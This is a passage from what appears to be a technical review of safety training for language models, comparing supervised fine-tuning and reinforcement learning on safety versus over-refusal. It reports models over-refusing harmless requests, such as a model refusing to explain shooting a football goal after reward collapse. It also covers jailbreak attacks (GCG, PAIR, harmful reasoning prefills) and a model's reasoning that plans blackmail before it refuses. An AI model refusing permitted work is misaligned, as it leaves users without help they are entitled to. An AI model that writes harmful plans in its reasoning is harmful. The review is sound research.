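If a developer labels a harmless question as harmful, a good answer still earns about 1 because it contains nothing harmful, whereas Mu and colleagues' rules would penalise it. Labelling a harmful question as harmless is more dangerous, because the preference model might then reward a harmful answer for being useful.

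Another weakness of TARS is that its harm scores come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed many harmful responses in Souly and colleagues' tests. TARS may therefore give full marks to some answers that people would call harmful.

Kim and colleagues also tried the preference model on harmful prompts. The resulting models had about the same balance between safety and refusal, but separate rewards let the researchers choose from a wider range. They could make the model safer by increasing the share of harmful prompts, but it then refused more often and its reasoning became shorter.

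### How a reward collapses into refusal

In early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model on harmful prompts alone, using only the safety reward. The reward quickly approached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model then refused harmless requests too.

When asked how to shoot a goal in football, this model reasoned that instructions might encourage someone to injure another player. It considered whether the user meant a video game, but decided that instructions would still be risky and offered to talk about football without explaining how to shoot. In a more extreme case, the model left its reasoning blank and gave a stock refusal. This happened when the earlier supervised data included examples with empty reasoning.

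A safety reward can push a model strongly towards refusing harmful prompts even if it barely favours refusals. Suppose that a reward gives every thoughtful answer to a harmful prompt 0.99 and every refusal 1. With the KL coefficient of 0.001 that TARS used, this lead of 0.01 would multiply the odds of refusing by $\exp(10)$, or about 22,000, at the exact optimum of the objective. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but a KL penalty this weak does little to offset even a small advantage for refusals.

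The model is also unlikely to recover by itself. Once every response to a prompt scores 1, all the GRPO advantages are zero, so the reward no longer favours longer reasoning or more useful answers.

The reward curve alone looks like a success, so developers need to track other measurements during training:

- **Response length:** a sharp fall while the reward levels off was the main warning in the TARS runs. In mathematics, by contrast, better performance usually comes with longer responses.
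- **Refusals of harmless prompts:** a small set of ordinary and boundary prompts, kept out of training, can reveal the problem directly.
- **Repetition:** a growing share of identical openings or empty reasoning suggests that the model has found one response that suits every harmful prompt.
- **Tied groups:** if most groups have identical rewards, the safety reward has little left to teach.

Developers should also read some responses, because a short answer may be a good one.

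Kim and colleagues stopped the collapse by adding harmless prompts scored by the separate task reward. Including boundary prompts among these reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. They also removed examples with empty reasoning from the supervised data. After training on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the model answered the football question at length.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* gives more evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce over-refusal when the reward pays for answering sensitive prompts. The model in this work could look up safety rules with a tool. These are the results for Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning:

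| | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful prompts, average of five tests | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Refused, average of five over-refusal tests | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Refused, XSTest | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| Refused, OR-Bench hard subset | 47.2% | 6.0% |

The drop in refusals on OR-Bench may overstate the improvement, because the sensitive prompts in the supervised data came from the larger OR-Bench set. Refusals on XSTest fell by less than half.

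The same work shows that a small reward term can eliminate a behaviour. To discourage unnecessary look-ups, the researchers tried subtracting 0.1 whenever the model consulted the rules on a sensitive prompt. The penalty was small compared with the 1.5 earned by a good answer, but within 50 steps the model had stopped consulting the rules on these prompts altogether.

GRPO's normalization may explain this. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but four are penalized for using the tool. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of −1 and the others +1, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. A safety reward that consistently favors refusals, even slightly, can have the same effect.

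### Setting a limit on harm

A developer who gives safety a fixed weight has to guess the right value before training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a limit on average harm and adjusts the weight automatically during training.

In this method, crowdworkers check each response for 14 kinds of harm and label it safe or unsafe. They then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful responses tend to have costs above zero and safe ones below zero.

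Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). PPO on the overall preferences improved helpfulness but left the model much less safe than the method that used separate judgements.

The training objective is to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]+d\le 0$$

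Here $R$ is the score from the reward model, $C$ is the score from the cost model, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues turned this into a problem that PPO can handle by introducing a multiplier, $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]+\lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

For any given $\lambda$, the model is trying to maximise $R-\lambda C$. An invented example shows why the size of the multiplier matters.

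| Response | Reward | Cost | Total, $\lambda=0.1$ | Total, $\lambda=1$ | Total, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 2 | 3 | 1.7 | −1 | −28 |
| Limited safe answer | 1.5 | −1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

The limited answer gets the highest reward only when the multiplier $\lambda$ is between 0.125 and 1.5. Below that range, the harmful answer ranks first. Above it, the bare refusal ranks first because the cost model scores it as safer than the limited answer, even though the limited answer is already safe.

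Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the model meets the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that accept images, gives the rule for each update:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes, and the logarithm keeps it positive. The system estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs. In the example, lowering $\lambda$ after the model becomes safe would help keep it from drifting towards bare refusals.

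### What the adjustable multiplier achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new preferences in each round and adding prompts from people who tried to provoke harmful answers. The share of test prompts that drew harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating from human judges also rose by 364 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

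The team also tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too heavily, and weights of 0.5 or less did the same for helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the adjustable version better.

A fixed weight might still work as well, because once the multiplier settles, the objective is the same as one with a fixed weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the problem has a convex–concave structure if training can choose from all possible policies. In that idealised case, the right fixed weight would lead to the same solution. The seven weights may have missed that value, or changing the weight during training may have helped. Either way, an adjustable multiplier saves the developer from training separately for each candidate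 weight.

The test prompts also came largely from safety categories and attempts to provoke harm, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. A limit on harm doesn't directly limit refusals, so training discourages needless refusals only by giving them a low helpfulness reward.

A more basic weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost of responses. Nine safe responses with a cost of −1 each and one very harmful response with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to meet the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they used the average.

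Later work has tried to strengthen or simplify the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with one that must hold with high confidence, and SafeDPO has the same goal but uses supervised learning instead of PPO. The paper's own method balances reward against cost during generation, without changing the model's parameters.

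Other researchers have changed the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, which removes the need to adjust a multiplier during training. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a maximum for the multiplier. In the invented example, a maximum below 1.5 would keep the limited answer ahead of the refusal, but a maximum that is too low might leave the model over the limit. The experiment used a model with 70 million parameters, far smaller than the models companies offer to the public.

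### Scoring reasoning and answers separately

The rewards above mostly judge the final answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a reasoning model needs to explore a sensitive prompt before deciding how to respond. They tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts. The models' reasoning was usually safe throughout, but when it turned harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

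Kim and Kumar concluded that the models were often only justifying a decision they had already made. In mathematics, a reasoning model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. The researchers wanted similar behaviour for safety, so they rewarded harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. They call the resulting model SEAR.

For a harmful prompt, the rewards for the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ are

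$$r_h(z)=\min\big(\max_i M_i(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_s(y)=1-\max_i M_i(y)$$

where $M_i$ is the moderation tool's score in category $i$. The cap of 0.3 means that the model gains nothing from making its reasoning extremely harmful. Harmless prompts, which made up half of the training set, have a separate reward for helpful answers that aren't refusals.

Two simpler versions failed. In the first, the researchers added the two scores and applied the total to the whole response. The model quickly learned to give safe answers, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful. In the second, they skipped any response whose answer already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers went together in the starting model.

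The final version computes the advantage for reasoning tokens from $r_h$ alone and the advantage for answer tokens from $r_s$ alone. It updates the model only on responses whose answer advantage isn't zero. With this version, the reasoning became moderately more harmful while the answers stayed safe.

Kim and Kumar combined resistance to two jailbreak methods and the share of harmless prompts answered, measured on three over-refusal sets, into one score. SEAR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930. Versions of the same size scored 0.892 with an answer reward alone and 0.910 with both rewards applied to the whole response. A TARS model with seven billion parameters scored 0.909. Each 1.5-billion-parameter version was an average of four training runs, because individual runs varied.

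The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. It penalizes one-sided models only lightly, since a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. Differences in the combined score are more meaningful alongside the separate rates for safety and over-refusal.

The researchers also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text and measured the safety of the answers that followed. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 on two sets of harmful prompts, ClearHarm and Fortress.

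| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| SEAR | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| Both rewards on the whole response | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Answer reward only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |

SEAR did better than a model about 20 times its size that had not had this training, but its lead over the other reinforcement learning versions was much smaller. The same grader supplied the training reward and the test scores, as in Mu and colleagues' automatic evaluation, so this test can't detect harmful content that the moderation tool misses.

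### Whether to reward harmful reasoning

There is a reasonable case for the idea, because attackers can push a model's reasoning in a harmful direction, and a model that has practised recovering should be harder to exploit. Qi and colleagues applied the same principle in their demonstrations of refusals after a harmful opening. SEAR's reasoning also stayed relevant to the prompt, so the model wasn't just adding toxic text to get the reward.

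But rewarding harm is an indirect way to teach careful judgement. A good analysis of an ambiguous request would compare its innocent and harmful meanings, whereas $r_h$ only measures how harmful the text sounds. SEAR also earns this reward only on harmful prompts, so any benefit has to carry over to the harmless prompts where over-refusal happens. The failed version showed that harmful reasoning can carry over too.

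A model's reasoning can be dangerous even when its answer is a refusal. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, SEAR responds to a prompt about blackmail by planning how to obtain explicit images and threaten the victim, then stops and refuses in its answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning still gets the plan. A company can hide the reasoning from users, but people who run an open model on their own computers can see all of it.

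Contrary evidence also comes from supervised training, where Zhang and colleagues made a model harder to attack by removing examples of weak vacillation from its training data. SEAR may avoid the same problem because it has a separate reward for a safe answer, but its advantage depends on that reward continuing to work on unfamiliar attacks.

The experiments give stronger evidence for rewarding reasoning and answers separately than for rewarding harmful thoughts. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration may work better. A useful next test would keep separate advantages for reasoning and answers but reward the model for considering both a harmless and a harmful reading of the prompt. If that reduced over-refusal as much as SEAR did, developers would have little reason to train a model to write harmful plans.

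## What direct comparisons show

A fair comparison of the two methods trains the same starting model on the same prompts, using about the same amount of computation. Few experiments meet all three conditions. Most of those that come close favour reinforcement learning, but several results from 2026 favour supervised training. Changing the data has often had a larger effect than changing the method.

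### Demonstrations, a rule-based reward or both

Mu and colleagues trained four versions of their medium-sized model, using safety demonstrations, the rule-based reward, both, or neither. The demonstrations were the ideal responses that a model had written for fitting the rule weights, so they included answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals. All four went through PPO with the same helpfulness reward model. The last row shows the version trained on human safety data, which had a different reward model. As before, the columns follow the paper's text rather than its table headings.

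| Safety training | Safe, before PPO | Safe, after PPO | Harmless prompts not refused, before PPO | Harmless prompts not refused, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 84.9% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| Demonstrations only | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Rule-based reward only | 71.1% | 95.8% | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Both | 89.7% | 94.5% | 90.0% | 93.7% |
| Human demonstrations and ratings | 90.9% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 75.3% |

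After PPO, the model with demonstrations was about four points safer than the one with no safety training and did not refuse harmless prompts more often. The safety reward alone made the model 11 points safer but raised wrong refusals from 4.4% to 11.2%. Using both kept nearly all of that safety gain and lowered wrong refusals to 6.3%.

The "demonstrations only" model was also trained with PPO for helpfulness, which changed it a good deal. Just after the supervised pass, it refused 10% of harmless prompts and gave an ideal refusal to 56% of the prompts that called for one. PPO for helpfulness cut refusals of harmless prompts to 4.4%, but the share of ideal refusals fell to zero. Starting from the same supervised checkpoint, PPO with the rule-based reward improved safety, reduced over-refusal, and raised ideal refusals to 77%.

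However, reinforcement learning did not reliably reduce over-refusal. With the rule-based reward, wrong refusals fell if the model started out cautious and rose if it started out permissive. With the reward model trained on human ratings, they rose from 11.3% to 24.7%.

As in the team's other automatic tests, the grader may score the models trained with its own reward too highly. Each result after PPO averages five checkpoints from the end of training, so it doesn't show how much a second run would differ. PPO also included safety prompts for every model except the one with no safety training.

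### Twenty small models on the same prompts

Kim and colleagues designed their TARS experiments to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of reasoning. They began with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gave it a short supervised warm-up on responses from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained it on 2,000 prompts in four ways, with about the same computation for each:

- **Supervised training:** the model imitated eight DeepSeek-R1 responses to each prompt, the same number that the reinforcement learning versions sampled.
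- **DPO:** the reward ranked eight responses to each prompt to make four pairs, and an extra supervised loss trained the model on the preferred ones.
- **Reinforcement learning without reasoning:** the model gave only answers, both in the warm-up and afterwards.
- **TARS:** the model reasoned before answering, and GRPO used the same reward.

The team trained five versions with each method, in which harmful prompts made up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total. One model can look safer than another simply by being more cautious, so the researchers used these versions to compare how much over-refusal each method caused at a given level of safety. They measured safety on HarmBench under four attacks and over-refusal on the safe half of XSTest.

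TARS had the best balance of the four. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat supervised training with reasoning, so the gain didn't come from reasoning alone. A larger share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer and more likely to refuse, but barely changed the supervised and DPO models. Supervised training tended to overfit its prompts, and changing the settings did not fix this.

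The one exception was under GCG, an attack that searches for text that will make the model begin its response in a chosen way. Supervised training with reasoning was safer against this attack than reinforcement learning without reasoning. Under PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, reinforcement learning without reasoning was the safer of the two. TARS did best under both attacks. The table compares the TARS and supervised models trained on an even mix of prompts.

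| | TARS | Supervised, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *PAIR* | | |
| Responses that finished their reasoning | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| Safe, if the reasoning finished | 94.5% | 73.0% |
| *GCG* | | |
| Responses that finished their reasoning | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Safe, if the reasoning finished | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| Safe, if it did not | 83.8% | 78.9% |

Together, the GCG rows imply that about 90% of responses from TARS were safe, compared with 82% from the supervised model.

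The exception probably has more to do with reasoning than with supervised training. Kim and colleagues aimed GCG at the start of the model's reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then gave a safe answer afterward. The test covered only the text after the reasoning, so these responses counted as safe, even though anyone who could read the reasoning would see the harmful answer. A model that doesn't reason wouldn't give a second, safe answer after the harmful one.

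The supervised models may also have learned from poor demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary responses taught safety far less well than training on those it wrote under stricter instructions. Better demonstrations might therefore have narrowed the gap in the TARS experiments. This explanation fits the DPO models less well, because they were trained with the same reward as TARS and still did worse. Unlike TARS, DPO did not keep training the model on new responses as it changed.

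### One Llama model, trained both ways

Xue and colleagues trained the same version of Llama 3, without its original safety training, by supervised fine-tuning and by PPO with a rule that checked whether a response was harmful. They tried each method with the generic Alpaca examples and with the 248 harmless examples matched to the harmful requests.

| Test | Before training | Supervised, generic data | Reinforcement, generic data | Supervised, matched data | Reinforcement, matched data |
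|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless prompts* | | | | | |
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 6.7% | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 95.75% | 0% | 0.99% | 0% |
| SQL-1K | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 67% | 56% | 18% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 98.48% | 59.21% | 57.09% |
| *Attack success* | | | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 8.22% | 7.95% | 25.33% |
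| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 0.30% | 2.12% | 9.70% |

With generic data, reinforcement learning avoided most of the damage to ordinary use. The model answered school mathematics and database questions and refused few of Koala's chat requests. But it refused almost everything on OR-Bench's hard subset, as the supervised model did.

The supervised model trained on matched data and the reinforcement learning model trained on generic data had nearly the same attack success rate on SORRY-Bench (8.0% and 8.2%). The supervised model refused 59% of OR-Bench prompts and 21% of Koala requests, compared with 98% and 7% for the reinforcement learning model. At similar safety, matched data therefore led to fewer refusals of the hardest boundary prompts, and reinforcement learning led to fewer refusals of ordinary requests.

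When trained on matched data, the reinforcement learning model refused fewer prompts than the supervised model in every harmless set, though by only two points on OR-Bench. But it was much less safe, with an attack success rate of 25% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 8% for the supervised model.

These results don't show which method has the better trade-off, because there is only one model for each combination of method and data. The KL penalty kept the reinforcement learning models close to a permissive starting point, while supervised training had no such penalty. A longer run or a weaker penalty might have made the reinforcement learning models safer and also more cautious.

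The keyword grader may also have skewed the comparison. If it missed more of the reinforcement learning models' refusals, those models would appear less safe and less over-cautious than they were, and the results do differ in those directions. However, missed refusals are unlikely to explain the whole drop in mathematics refusals from 96% to zero.

### Reasoning ability after safety training

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two reasoning models on the 1,000 prompts in Wang and colleagues' STAR-1 set. The supervised versions imitated STAR-1's demonstrations. The reinforcement learning versions generated their own responses, and a general preference reward model scored them. AttaQ and AIR-Bench measure safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other columns give accuracy on science and mathematics questions.

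| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 30.5% |
| with supervised training | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 40.6% |
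| with supervised training | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% | 42.6% |
| with reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% | 44.1% |

Reinforcement learning was safer on both tests and did better in seven of the eight reasoning comparisons. The exception was GPQA with Qwen3-8B. Most of the differences are small, and each year's AIME set has only 30 problems.

The experiment did not test for over-refusal. AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so reinforcement learning may have scored higher there partly by making the models refuse more. STAR-1's demonstrations are known to cause over-refusal, so a comparison on XSTest would have been especially useful.

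### Results that favour supervised training

Supervised training looks better when the demonstrations come from the model itself. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to harmful and harmless prompts from a frozen copy of a reasoning model. When a prompt was harmful, they told the model so and instructed it to refuse. They removed unsafe responses with a safety classifier, then fine-tuned the model on the rest without the added instruction.

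On Qwen3-0.6B, this method was safer than GRPO and kept similar reasoning ability. It took about one-seventh as long, including data generation. The model was still far from safe, with a harmful answer rate of 40% on HarmBench, down from 68%. Its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose only slightly, from 5.2% to 6.4%.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain GRPO with six supervised methods on four larger models. The table includes two of the supervised methods. In each cell, the first figure is the average rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the second is the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts.

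| Model | No safety training | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% / 0.8% | 24.9% / 6.8% | 5.8% / 2.8% | 33.0% / 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% / 0.4% | 18.3% / 6.8% | 5.6% / 1.2% | 20.0% / 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% / 1.2% | 49.9% / 2.4% | 39.2% / 0.4% | 30.8% / 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% / 0.4% | 14.1% / 12.0% | 24.9% / 1.6% | 13.0% / 25.6% |

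ThinkSafe was much safer than GRPO on the Qwen3 models and refused few harmless prompts. On the distilled models, GRPO was safer than ThinkSafe but refused more harmless prompts. The largest distilled model refused 25.6% of them after GRPO, twice the rate for STAR-1.

GRPO may have struggled because the models produced too few safe responses to reward. The team first studied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. If each response to a prompt is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds is

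$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

A group of eight responses has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe ones when half of the model's responses are safe, 34% when 5% are safe and only 8% when 1% are safe. If all eight are unsafe, every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't push the model towards safety. This happened in half the groups. An entropy bonus, a common extra term that encourages variety, can then make the unsafe responses more varied without making them rarer. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they show the model a safe response even if it would never have written one.

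The table's results call for caution. Plain GRPO was a baseline, so the team may have tuned it less thoroughly than its own method, which mixes demonstrations into reinforcement learning. Several of the supervised results for Qwen3-4B are identical to those in *ThinkSafe*, which suggests the team reused them. Lee and colleagues trained all their models with LoRA, which may explain why STAR-1 had so little effect. Here a seven-billion-parameter STAR-1 model refused 2.4% of the safe XSTest prompts, whereas one of the same size refused 34% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

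Reinforcement learning can also undo safe behaviour learned in supervised training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a model that handled medication refill requests and could ask questions before deciding.

| Training | Overall score | Score on high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 |
| Supervised | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 |

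The supervised model asked too many questions in harmless cases, which lowered its overall score. GRPO taught it to ask fewer, but its score on high-risk cases then fell below the untrained model's. The same could happen with refusals, because if harmful requests are only a small part of training, the total reward can rise even when the model gives harmful answers more often.

### Learning from the model's own responses

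One possible reason for the advantage of reinforcement learning is that the model learns from its own responses instead of copying a teacher. Lee and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this should change the model less. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that a safety filter accepts, and $p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$ the distribution after filtering. For any distribution $q$ that contains only accepted responses,

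$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^{+}_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to be made safe. It is about 1.6 if the filter accepts 20% of the model's responses. The second term is zero only if training uses the model's own accepted responses in their original proportions. Training on a teacher's responses nearly always increases the second term.

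Reinforcement learning can have the same target as supervised training on filtered responses. Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for any other. In Rafailov and colleagues' exact solution, accepted responses keep their relative probabilities, while the odds of a rejected response relative to an accepted one shrink by a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so the result is almost exactly $p^{+}_{\text{ref}}$. In theory, supervised training could therefore match this kind of reinforcement learning without sampling throughout training, but Lee and colleagues' instruction to refuse changes the relative probabilities of responses to harmful prompts.

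Jia and colleagues found other signs that a teacher's text needs to suit the model being trained. Supervised training on STAR-1, which came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the AttaQ score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39, but raised that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than the distilled model but finished with a lower one, and it assigned a lower probability to STAR-1's text.

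Training a model on its own responses isn't enough to prevent over-refusal, however. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* trained a model on its own safe responses to the harmful prompts that it most often failed to refuse. The model still over-refused, and adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks remedied this.

The filter also affects how often the trained model refuses harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues' classifier checked only for harm, so a mistaken refusal could pass it and become a demonstration. Training on these demonstrations can preserve a low refusal rate but does little to reduce a high one. To correct an over-cautious model, the developer would need a filter that also rejects wrong refusals, or a reward that penalises them.

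### Forgetting less

Jia and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of what it already knew than supervised training does. They cite *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which argues this for online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new responses. Jia and colleagues' own reasoning results fit this explanation. Kim and colleagues likewise found that TARS did better than supervised training and DPO on tasks unlike those in its training data.

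Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain their seven-billion-parameter model was at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where its reasoning might change direction. On mathematics problems, average uncertainty was 3.12 before safety training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised training. On harmful prompts, reinforcement learning lowered it the most, from 0.24 to 0.09. They conclude that reinforcement learning reduced unsafe exploration but preserved exploration in mathematics. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not change the uncertainty directly to test whether accuracy would change too.

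Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve more ability than supervised training. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GRPO lowered the largest distilled model's average reasoning score by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for STAR-1 and 0.1 for ThinkSafe, which uses supervised training on the model's own responses. All three methods raised the average score on the two Qwen3 models. The refill experiment shows that reinforcement learning can also erode a safety procedure if the reward favours skipping it.

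### Different refusal circuits

The training method might also change how a model internally produces a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared plain refusal demonstrations, demonstrations with reasoning, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In the table, the first figure is attack success on StrongREJECT prompts and the second is the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts.

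| Model | Plain demonstrations | Demonstrations with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Reasoning and preference training each beat plain demonstrations on both measures. The supervised versions used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO, the preference method, requires paired responses and used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, so its lead may come partly from its data.

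The researchers computed the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. In all three models, plain demonstrations and ORPO produced directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by reasoning demonstrations. The researchers also replaced the activations of individual components to see how each affected refusal. In Llama, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, had the strongest effect after training on plain demonstrations. After training on reasoning demonstrations, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately, had the strongest effect.

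Reasoning thus changed the mechanism more than preference training did. This is evidence that reasoning data matters, but because the experiment included no online reinforcement learning, it doesn't show that the advantage of reward-based training comes from a different circuit. A circuit's location also doesn't predict over-refusal. MLP blocks dominated the circuit in Qwen3-8B under all three methods, yet the model's refusal rate on XSTest ranged from 24% to 62%.

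Kim and colleagues examined models trained with reinforcement learning and found that TARS separated GCG attack prompts from safe XSTest prompts more clearly than the other three methods did. They measured the separation after reducing the models' representations to two dimensions, which can distort distances, so the result is weak evidence about the cause.

### Method, data and reasoning

The choice of data had some of the largest effects. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, supervised training on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score from 0.37 to 0.76, while supervised training on SafeChain left it at 0.37. Switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning on STAR-1's prompts added only 0.02. Xue and colleagues' matched examples lowered the supervised model's refusals on OR-Bench by 41 points, while changing the training method but keeping generic data lowered them by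 one.

The mix of prompts also affects the results of reinforcement learning. When Mu and colleagues raised the ratio of harmful prompts to harmless ones, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests. Two methods tested with different mixes could therefore appear to differ even if they had the same trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

The effect of reasoning is clearest when the training prompts stay the same. In Gemma 2 9B, adding reasoning to the demonstrations cut refusals on XSTest from 36% to 0.8% and made the model safer. TARS also balanced safety and refusals better than the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. If a reinforcement learning model that reasons were compared with a supervised model that doesn't, some of the difference would be due to reasoning rather than reinforcement learning.

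Kim and colleagues' models trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning beat supervised models that did reason, which is the best evidence that the training method itself has an effect. Both used the same prompts and similar amounts of computation, and the result held across several prompt mixes. But it comes from a single small model, and the supervised versions were trained to imitate another model's responses.

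Chance can also account for small gaps. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a study of mathematics and general tasks, found that DPO scores for a three-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of two points across random seeds. Online methods led offline methods by 8.9 points on school mathematics but by less than half a point on harder problems. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance when the researchers ran the same trained model twice.

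An experiment that isolates the effect of the training method would need to train the supervised model on its own responses, filtered with the same reward that reinforcement learning uses. It would also need to test both methods with several prompt mixes and random seeds. Lee and colleagues' comparison of supervised training with GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B is closer to this design, and it found that supervised training produced a safer model with fewer resources.

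## Running the two stages together

Developers who combine the two methods have to decide how much supervised training to do and which prompts to use for reinforcement learning. They also have to keep some prompts out of both stages, or their tests won't reliably measure how the model handles new prompts.

### Why the supervised pass comes first

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model writes. If a model always refuses the question about the Python process, there are no answers to reward, and a GRPO group of eight refusals with equal rewards provides no training signal.

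In the TARS runs, Kim and colleagues sampled 24 responses to each prompt, eight in each of three epochs. If a model answers a boundary prompt 10% of the time, there is a 92% chance that it will answer at least once in 24 responses. If it answers only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 21%. Both figures assume that training on other prompts doesn't change the rate. Demonstrations can raise the rate before reinforcement learning starts.

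The supervised pass also teaches the response format. TARS began with an ordinary chat model, which would probably have failed to earn the format reward almost every time without this pass.

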